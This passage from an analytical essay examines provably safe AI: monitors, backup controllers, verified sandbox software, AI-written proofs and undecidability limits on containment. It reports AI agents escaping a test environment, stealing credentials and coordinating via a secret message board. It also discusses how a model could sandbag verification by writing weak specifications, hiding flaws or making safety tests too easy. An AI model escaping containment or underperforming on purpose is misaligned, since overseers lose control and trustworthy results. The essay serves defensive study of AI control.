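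Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would keep to the narrow uses. Some advocates hope to use AI as a tool for writing verified software, which would then do the work in place of a general AI agent. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so somebody will still use it for them. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and carrying out the answer.

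A gatekeeper is a partial answer because it can check an agent's actions as well as a tool's answers. The payment controller, for example, did not depend on the AI being only a tool. But a gatekeeper has no effect on an AI that someone runs without one. When a commenter suggested that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge" and said that the designs that would guarantee peace require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Timely agreement on even a shared gatekeeper now looks unlikely, which seriously weakens the claim to control every AGI, though not a guarantee for one company's system.

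### When the model turns out to be wrong

Supporters do not expect every world model to be right, so the framework has included monitors and a backup controller from the start. One version, the *black-box simplex* architecture, needs no long-range proof about the advanced AI. At each step, the system checks whether the backup could still bring everything to safety if the AI stayed in control for another two steps. If the system can't confirm this, the backup takes over immediately.

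This is a strong answer to Dickson's remark about short periods of time, because a series of short guarantees can protect a system for as long as it runs. The car controller that always leaves enough room to brake works similarly. But someone still has to prove that the backup works from every state in which the system might need it, and that proof also relies on a model.

The car on the wet road shows how a monitor can fail. The car needs about 67 metres to stop, but its controller starts to brake with only about 36 left. A monitor that measures how hard the brakes slow the car would detect the problem only then, about 30 metres too late. A rain sensor, or a brake test at the start of the journey, might give enough warning. With a monitor, the guarantee assumes that weak brakes will always be detected while the car can still stop, rather than that the brakes are always strong.

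The new assumption is usually easier to defend, so the monitor improves the guarantee. If a proof depends on a condition, it makes sense to check that condition. One sceptic's objection, that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, therefore applies only to unconditional guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues can give this reply without conceding much, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the proof alone makes harm impossible.

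A fallback also requires a safe state that the system can switch to. A car can stop at the side of the road and a factory can shut down, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or make a leaked secret private again. For harms like these, the system has to prevent the first violation, because a monitor that detects it afterwards is too late.

### The July 2026 escape

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were working on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for these tasks. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected login credentials. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released a 37-page technical account in August, on the same day that the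 research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents had cooperated through a secret message board.

Defenders of proof can fairly cite the incident as a failure of testing rather than of formal proof, since nobody had tried to prove the environment safe. It also happened entirely in software, where Dickson's points about cells and brains don't apply.

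It still supports Dickson's first objection, because the real environment differed from the one OpenAI had assumed, and a proof would have had the same gap as the tests. It also shows a limit of gatekeepers. As Kang and Kim explain, a monitor contains a program only if every way out leads through the monitor. If engineers can list all the ways out, they can check each one, but the list may still not match the deployed system.

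A formal model might have helped less directly, because somebody writing one would have had to state what each component could do, and a reviewer could have questioned the statement that turned out to be false. Hatfield-Dodds could answer that people doing ordinary threat modelling ask the same question without a proof. We can't know whether either method would have exposed the flaw. A formal model has the advantage that the proof fails if it needs an assumption nobody has written down, whereas people can forget to ask a question.

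### Whether AI help has come in time

Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but not to transform the harder work of building models and specifications. Dickson reasoned that AGI, as most people define it, would only match human experts, who had already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling, brain scanning and proof systems. Adding many more such experts might not make a decisive difference soon. Dickson concluded that major AI support for guarantees against serious threats would come with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late. Omohundro, by contrast, cited experts who expected AI to match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026.

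Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving has clearly held up. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as the 2023 one, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, by a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. One of those proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. Dickson had allowed for such progress, but the argument that more expert-level work would change little now looks weak for any field where a computer can check the results.

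Kang and Kim point out that a program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a world model is. An AI can try thousands of proofs and keep those the kernel accepts. If it proposes a thousand models of how a virus affects people, someone has to compare them with experiments. As a commenter noted about vaccines, trials take months even when the design is quick. Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling has therefore held up better than the pessimism about expert-level AI. ARIA's programme fits this pattern, since it dropped its plan to train specialised AI, but its goals in May 2026 still included a language for world models.

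Dickson's prediction about superintelligence remains open. As supporters expect, AI could speed up modelling well before superintelligence by searching the scientific literature, suggesting parts of a model and looking for cases that contradict it. Human experts would then check a draft instead of writing one. But Dickson was right to worry about timing, since AI agents were already breaking into another company's servers by July 2026.

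## The case for proving the software around the AI

Those agents had to escape a test environment built from ordinary software before they could attack anyone, and engineers already know how to prove things about such software. A middle position in the debate is therefore to formally verify the programs that confine and protect the AI model, but not the model itself.

An AI agent usually runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what it can reach. The operating system keeps the agent's programs out of other programs' memory and files. Shared code libraries read the files and messages the agent produces. Access controls determine which requests are allowed, and cryptography protects passwords, messages and the files that contain the model. A single flaw in any of these may let the agent escape.

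A proof about the software around an AI covers every input, so it holds whether the input comes from a careless user, a criminal or an AI much cleverer than either. The proof also needs a far smaller world model than guaranteed safe AI would need for a virus or a city, since the model only has to describe a processor and perhaps an operating system. Specifications are easier to write too, because a requirement like "no program can read another program's memory" is much more precise than "don't harm humans".

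The need for such proofs is growing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that most software is full of bugs, that AI can now easily find and exploit them, and that the standard defences are no longer enough. For a long time, though, proofs cost too much for almost everyone.

### Where the bugs were in earlier verified systems

The core of seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying that code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At the same pace, verifying a million lines of C would take about 2,300 person-years.

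In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported that testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and that the proof then exposed another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and none were errors in the underlying algorithm. Most of the remaining risk was in the proof's assumptions about assembly code, start-up and hardware.

An experiment with Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter whose software ran partly on seL4, closely resembled the situation of a confined AI. Hartnett (2016), in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, described how professional hackers spent six weeks attacking it. They began with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, much as an agent begins inside its sandbox, but could not take control of the rest. This was only a test, and a cleverer attacker might have done better, but it covered the real machine,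 including the parts that the proof assumed to work correctly.

A proof about C code guarantees little about the running program if the compiler translates the C into machine code incorrectly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

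In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

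Csmith found wrong translations in the part of CompCert that reads the C code, which the proof did not yet cover. It also exposed a missing limit in CompCert's model of one processor. Certain numbers in that processor's instructions have to fit into 16 bits, and CompCert sometimes produced larger ones, which the next program in the chain caught. This is the same mistake as in the payment controller, where the proof left out the size of the chip's counter. Csmith found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, although it found bugs in that part of every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, its latest version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find a wrong translation.

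*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the *shim*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

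The proof of one of the systems, Chapar, assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice. Real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could make the copies of the data differ. Another system, Verdi, could lose data if it crashed while saving a snapshot to disk.

The pattern has continued with AI-era tools. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. This exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The error was in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run.

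In these studies, proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The results are less encouraging for whole systems, because an attacker would naturally target the parts that the proof doesn't cover, such as the shim or the runtime. A proof that starts from the machine code the processor runs leaves fewer of these parts, because the compiler and the runtime are then either inside the proof or irrelevant to it. Until 2026, such proofs were rarely practical for ordinary software.

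### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each test is a short program that passes an input to part of a library to see whether anything goes wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported using Claude to turn many of these tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the total as 239 tests from 123 libraries.

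The property is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program should be using, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer. An assertion is a check that programmers put in their code to stop the program if one of their assumptions is false.

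A fuzz test checks for the same failures, but only on the inputs it tries. There are more than 2^(500 million) possible inputs under 64 MB, compared with 2^54 multiplications in Dijkstra's example.

Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test, together with the library code it uses, for RISC-V, an open processor design. They then expressed the test's expected outcome as a formal property of the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) checked it. The compiler does not have to be trusted, because the proof is about the machine code, which would contain any bug the compiler had introduced.

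*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian account of the work, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person will ever read most of these proofs. The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. That comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program does not fail in certain ways.

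Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A failed proof can lead quite directly to a bug. If the prover cannot show that a write stays within its buffer, the next step is to look for an input that would take it outside, and sometimes such an input exists.

Claude wrote repairs for the bugs it found. A proof about a repaired library does not protect people still running the old version, and a repair can also change what the library does. If Claude had fixed a crash by making the library reject some valid files, the no-crash proof would still hold. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those it could not prove and some of the trusted components. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has invited others to check them.

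The proofs also use a model of the environment. The program in this model is single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover bugs that arise when two parts of a program run at once. The model also has a fixed amount of memory and a formal description of how Linux responds to requests. The theorem doesn't apply to the same library compiled for another kind of processor, because the machine code is different.

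Leip (2026) reports progress on that last point in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Two security companies proved how a complete Linux program behaves on x86, a processor family much more common in deployment than RISC-V and considerably harder to model. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

The 123 libraries also have only 239 tests, about two each on average, and a function that no test calls has no guarantee. More importantly, a program can exit normally and still do the wrong thing. An access-control library that approves every request without crashing would satisfy the property.

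Programmers call such errors *logic bugs*. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as conflicts with the implicit rules that govern how software should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that rules out only those failures will miss them. To rule out logic bugs, someone must first write down the implicit rules.

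In at least one case, Claude proved something stronger than the no-crash property. It proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for zlib's data format. Few libraries have such a clear specification. For the others, the no-crash property still helps a lot with containment, since buffer overflows are a well-known way to escape a sandbox.

### Signal's cryptography

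Cryptographic code can leak a secret without crashing, so proving that it won't crash is not enough. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a verification of part of Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. They report that the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a length of about 6.5 million.

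The proof covered a compiled test program, or *harness*, that uses Signal's code to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. It did not cover all of Signal's library, and it excluded group chats, for example. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) describes the result as a proof that the implementation has the security properties the team specified. DeepMind has put the proofs online.

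Verifying machine instructions covers the compiled code, which most work on cryptographic protocols leaves out. Researchers usually verify a simplified symbolic model of a protocol instead, as Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2025) explain in *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations*. A good design can therefore pass even if the program that people install contains a mistake.

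The symbolic models also leave out *side channels*, such as timing leaks and the traces that an operation leaves in the processor's memory. Verifying machine instructions can still miss these, because a list of instructions and their results may not include timing. Nasrabadi and colleagues therefore add a *leakage contract*, which states what an attacker can observe when each instruction runs. Their analysis holds only for processors that leak no more than the contract allows.

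Any proof about encrypted messaging depends on two other assumptions. One is that the ciphers are hard to break, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in common use. The other is that the attacker has not taken over the phone, since anyone who controls it can read messages on the screen.

According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, human experts decided what to prove, the agents proved it, and the whole process took four weeks. People had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind says such work used to take expert teams years.

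As a further check, the team took two bugs that Signal had already fixed and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is evidence about the specification as well as the agents, because the proofs would have been impossible if the specification had been too weak to exclude those bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a kind that people had already thought of.

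Microsoft is also verifying new code in SymCrypt, which supplies cryptography to Windows and its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs covering all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions. Apple has published a plan to verify its own cryptographic library, corecrypto. Proofs like these may soon cover much of the cryptography that an AI company would use to protect its models.

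### Why people still have to review the specification

Nobody has proved Claude or Gemini safe, but a sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs from any source. Kleppmann therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, and says in *Prediction* (2025) that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. That is a little too strong, because a bug in Lean made a bogus proof appear correct, as Trail of Bits describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

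Even a perfect checker gives no protection against a bad specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked a model to formalise some of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. The model had chosen the abstractions and assumptions itself. If it misunderstood what the software was for, its specification could contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof would still succeed.

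They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. For a similar reason, Keles, who is very optimistic about the technology, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things by calling a system "formally verified". Someone told only that a library is formally verified cannot tell whether it always follows a published standard or merely never crashes.

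So far this concerns honest mistakes, but a model might also do poor work on purpose. Suppose a company asks such a model to verify a sandbox. It cannot make the kernel accept a proof that isn't there, so if it holds back on the proof, the result is a missing proof. People will notice that, although they may wrongly conclude that the problem was too hard. (The same doubt applies to any list of programs that a model "could not prove".)

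If the model also writes the specification, it can hold back without leaving the proof visibly incomplete. It could omit one of the ways a program can send data out of the sandbox, or add a harmless-looking assumption that excludes the dangerous inputs. The proof would still be valid, so a reviewer would have to find the problem by reading the specification. Reviewers should spend their limited time there, because a page of definitions is much easier to check than millions of lines of proof.

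Both large projects in autumn 2026 limited this risk. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, so Claude did not choose what counted as a failure. DeepMind's experts set the properties for Signal. Reintroducing old bugs, as DeepMind did, is another good defence, and a reviewer could do it with bugs the model has never seen. But existing tests mostly look for crashes, and experts who can write good security specifications are rare.

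### Harm from permitted actions

Even if the sandbox's specification is perfect, an agent can do harm without escaping, by misusing the actions it is allowed to take. An agent allowed to send emails can send a fraudulent one, and an agent allowed to write code can hide a flaw in it. The payment controller guarantees that the agent never spends more than 100, but the agent can still pay all 100 to a thief.

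A model that deliberately does poor work also uses only the permissions that its job requires, so verified operating systems and unbreakable cryptography would not stop it from doing so.

Supporters can reply that verified software is meant to ensure that limits on an agent are enforced. If a company allows its agent to spend 100, it can decide in advance whether it could bear to lose 100. Without a trustworthy controller to enforce that limit, it doesn't know how much it is risking. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions, require a person to approve certain actions and keep a record of everything the agent does. These safeguards also run on software, and they are much less effective if the agent can forge an approval or edit the record.

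Verification can also protect people outside the organisation running the AI, because an agent that is allowed to send requests to the internet can do less damage if the servers receiving them have no exploitable bugs. That requires other organisations to verify their software and install the verified versions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as its lower-risk option, starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans for their adoption. It also calls for other measures that can cover larger programs sooner, which seems right, since the software around a typical AI system is far larger than 200,000 lines.

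This is a good reply when the worry is escape, theft or an attack on other computers. It helps less with misuse of permissions when the work requires many of them. An agent that searches for proofs needs almost none, but one that manages a company's accounts needs many, and the losses it could cause within its limits may be large. Research is harder still, because the harm may lie in the quality of the work. A laboratory that asks a model to write safety tests must give it permission to do so, and no access rule can separate a good test from one the model has deliberately made too easy.

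## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

The proofs about seL4, Signal and the 123 libraries each concern a particular program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can settle such questions for every program. Some researchers have concluded from theorems like Turing's that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI, but whether that follows depends on what the theorems cover.

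### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if a single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Turing's theorem is that this question is undecidable. (Turing's own version was about whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol, which Kang and Kim describe as equivalent.)

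To see why, suppose that some procedure H always answered correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "doesn't halt", D stops. When D is given its own code, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such procedure exists.

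We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no system of checkable certificates can cover all the programs that never halt and only those. If one did, we could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching for its certificate, since one of the two would eventually succeed. Formal proofs are checkable certificates, so if a theory proves only true statements, there is some program that runs forever but that the theory cannot prove runs forever.

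*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends undecidability to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. "It never outputs a number above 100" is an example. The theorem doesn't cover what a program does while running, since two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them reads a forbidden file. An escape from a sandbox also happens during a run, so Kang and Kim prove their safety result directly rather than by applying Rice's theorem.

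### Why no procedure sorts all programs

Their proof turns the halting problem into a question about safety. Suppose a program is safe if it never pays out more than 100, and let Q be a program that pays out 101. For any program M, we can write a new program that simulates M without making any payments, then runs Q if the simulation ends. This new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. We could therefore use a procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe to determine whether any M halts. Since no procedure can determine that for every M, no such sorting procedure exists.

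The argument works only if some program breaks the rule, and if running a harmless computation first neither breaks the rule nor prevents the later violation. Most rules about payments, files or escapes meet these conditions, but a rule with a time limit may not. Suppose the rule forbids overspending only during the first million steps. A program can read at most a million symbols of its input in that time, so there are finitely many cases, and a computer could in principle check them all.

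Kang and Kim also consider whether a very good AI model could get around the theorem. Systems that look for exploits or proofs often combine a model that proposes candidates with a checker that tests them. Kang and Kim allow any computable proposer and any budget of attempts set by a computable rule. The system answers "yes" if some candidate passes and "no" if the budget runs out. Every "yes" is right, because the checker has confirmed it. But if the question is undecidable, the system wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases.

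Any system that tries to answer an undecidable question must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, we could list the correct answers to those cases in a table, check the table first for each new case, and use the system for everything else. The combination would always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable question. The proof doesn't depend on how good the proposer is, so the result holds even for a model trained on every exploit ever written.

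The result means that an attacker's failure to find an exploit is never a proof of safety, however capable the attacker was. An unsuccessful search for a safety proof is less dangerous, because the people who ran it know they have no guarantee. The result doesn't show that mistakes are common, since a better model might find every flaw in the programs people use and still fail on infinitely many programs that nobody would write.

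### Building a program together with its proof

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. For any one program, a trivial procedure gives the right answer, because either "always print *safe*" or "always print *unsafe*" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and a proof can show that. A designer can also choose a program whose safety is easy to prove. Kang and Kim recommend that engineers build the systems that contain AI agents this way and prove them safe before deployment, rather than build them first and look for a proof afterwards.

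A gatekeeper for AI-written code faces a harder problem, since it may receive any program. But it can run only programs that come with a valid safety proof and reject the rest, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, so it doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. By Turing's theorem, it will reject some safe programs. This limits the gatekeeper's usefulness but doesn't force it to let dangerous programs through.

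This reply answers most of the best-known impossibility argument about AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) models a superintelligence as a program that can run any other program, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. The paper argues that containing it would require a procedure that determines whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans, and proves that no such procedure exists. The proof uses the same reduction as the payment example. For any program T, it considers a program that runs T and then harms people, so predicting the harm would solve the halting problem.

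The mathematics is correct, but the argument assumes that containment requires predicting exactly whether each program will cause harm. The payment controller limits an agent's spending without predicting anything about the agent. The worry that a superintelligence will find a way around the controller is serious, but it concerns the model of the controller's surroundings, not computability. The theorem does rule out a container that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run.

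### Safe, trusted and as capable as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, even if it may answer "don't know". They call a system *safe* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. A system counts as *AGI* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

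In the simplest case, the system A always finishes, involves no randomness, and judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always halts, G loops forever. Otherwise G stops. If A is safe, it can't output that G always halts, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So A outputs something else, and G stops. A person who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always halts, but A can't give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever.

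The person's proof assumes that A is safe. Without that assumption, the person can prove only that *if* A is safe, then G always halts, and the argument does not rule out A proving that too. Similarly, under Gödel's second theorem, someone who assumes that a theory is consistent can prove more than the theory can.

The person's advantage comes from G running A and has little to do with being human. Another AI that trusted A could use the same premise to solve the problem. If G instead waited for a particular person's verdict and then did the opposite, that person would be unable to answer correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also point out that developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but another program of the same kind would then defeat the new version.

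This limitation seems minor for somebody who wants provable safety, because a gatekeeper that outputs "don't know" about G can refuse to run it. A system that failed only on programs built around its own verdicts would still be an AGI by most ordinary standards. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they speculate that programs that call the AI judging them may not be far-fetched once AI is in general use.

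Replacing definite answers with probabilities doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a system always finishes, and for any program it either estimates the probability that the program will halt or abstains. Suppose also that its estimates are always within 0.25 of the true probability. Panigrahy and Sharan show that some program then halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

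### A limit based on complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on verification that comes from the amount of information in an AI's behaviour. Hasan combines an input, the AI's output and a policy into one string of bits, x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output obeys the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so it is very low for a million zeros and usually about a million for a million random bits. Hasan models the verifier as a theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list.

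The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large number n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof follows an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the verifier could prove that some x has no description shorter than n bits. A program could go through the verifier's proofs in turn until it found one of a statement like this, and then print the x that the statement mentions. The program has to contain only the verifier's axioms and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. The program is then a description of x shorter than n bits, although the verifier has proved that there isn't one.

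Hasan also assumes that compliant strings are common, so that some of them must be very complex, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex ones. This does not follow. The verifier cannot prove that K(x) is above n, but it doesn't have to prove this to certify an output. Suppose the policy is that the output must be an even number. About half of all possible outputs comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. The verifier can certify a random even number with a million digits by looking at the last digit, even though it can't prove that the number has no shorter description.

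Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This is good advice, but it would not help if Hasan's conclusion were right, because the verifier would still have to accept the proof. Some policies do have compliant outputs with no proof of compliance. For example, if the outputs are programs and the policy is that they must never overspend, any sound theory will fail to prove that some safe programs are safe. But this limit comes from the halting problem, and it can affect short programs as well as complex ones.

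### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. This makes a practical difference for very small systems. If the payment controller with an 8-bit total also stores each request in eight bits, it has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible combinations of total and request. A computer could try them all in well under a second and would find the overflow. With 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. The proof for the repaired controller, which tests whether x ≤ 100 − total, is equally short for both chips. People can verify the larger controller because it has a simple invariant, not because its memory is finite.

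The self-referential argument also applies to halting within a time limit. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A on the program's own code and stops as soon as A outputs that the program won't halt within T steps. If A gave that answer early enough for the program to halt within T steps, the answer would be false. So a safe A has to output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. Someone who trusts A can prove that the program doesn't halt within T steps, and the proof is equally short for every T.

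### A single program that ZFC cannot prove safe

The advice to build a program together with its proof assumes that the program has a proof, and some safe programs don't. The clearest examples involve ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows. If ZFC is consistent, a program that searches ZFC's derivations for a contradiction runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever.

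Such a program can be surprisingly small. A *Turing machine* reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. If it uses only 0 and 1, its whole program is a table with two instructions for each of its *states*. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives a history of the smallest known machines that ZFC cannot prove run forever. The record was broken several times in October 2026.

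| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

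The latest machine in this list has just 430 instructions. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a 192-state machine, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory, so it doesn't break this record.

Relative consistency helps make the machines small. Ligocki and House explain that Wade's 432-state machine leaves out two of ZFC's axioms, choice and regularity. A proof of a contradiction in full ZFC can be translated into one in the smaller theory, so the machine still halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The theory behind the 230-state machine is smaller still, and theHigherGeometer (2026) describes it as apparently a single axiom scheme.

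Ligocki warned that the machines down to 432 states could contain minor bugs, because he knew of no formal verification of them. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states come with Rocq proofs that people wrote with AI help.

Suppose someone connects the 215-state machine to a bank account so that it pays out 101 if it ever halts. If ZFC is consistent, this program never breaks the payment rule, but ZFC cannot prove that it is safe. This matters little to anyone who already relies on safety proofs in ZFC. Those proofs are reliable only if ZFC is consistent, and basic arithmetic is enough to prove that if ZFC is consistent, the program never overspends. The guarantee for this program therefore depends on the same assumption as a guarantee for an ordinary one.

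The limit is more serious when a program's safety depends on the consistency of a stronger theory. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 493-state machine that tests the consistency of ZFC plus an axiom about *subtle cardinals*, infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Knowing that this machine never halts requires assuming more than the consistency of ZFC, and a sceptic could reasonably decline to make that assumption.

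Nobody knows the size of the smallest machine for which ZFC cannot prove whether it halts. The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on an empty tape. Anyone who knew BB(215) could run the 215-state machine for that many steps and find out whether ZFC is consistent. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a fixed set of axioms can therefore determine only finitely many busy beaver numbers. A proof in Rocq has settled BB(5), so the first busy beaver number that ZFC cannot determine is between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

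In practice, people get stuck on much smaller programs, for which a proof may well exist. Nobody has yet proved whether Antihydra, a machine with only six states, ever halts. The problem is similar to the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, determining BB(6) requires solving a problem of this kind.

Failing for years to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, described a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For ten years, nobody could prove that it runs forever. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. The generalized version includes the original,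 so the machine never halts.

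## How far a proof checker can be trusted

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which nobody will read, so confidence in it depends on the programs that checked it. One of them was con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the Lean community turned to con-leche when the proof appeared. Joachim Breitner had just created the checker, after a summer in which people kept finding bugs in the ordinary ones.

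Relying on a checked proof means trusting that the checker's code is right, that its theory is consistent and that the theorem means what people think it means. Any one of these can be false even when the other two are true.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

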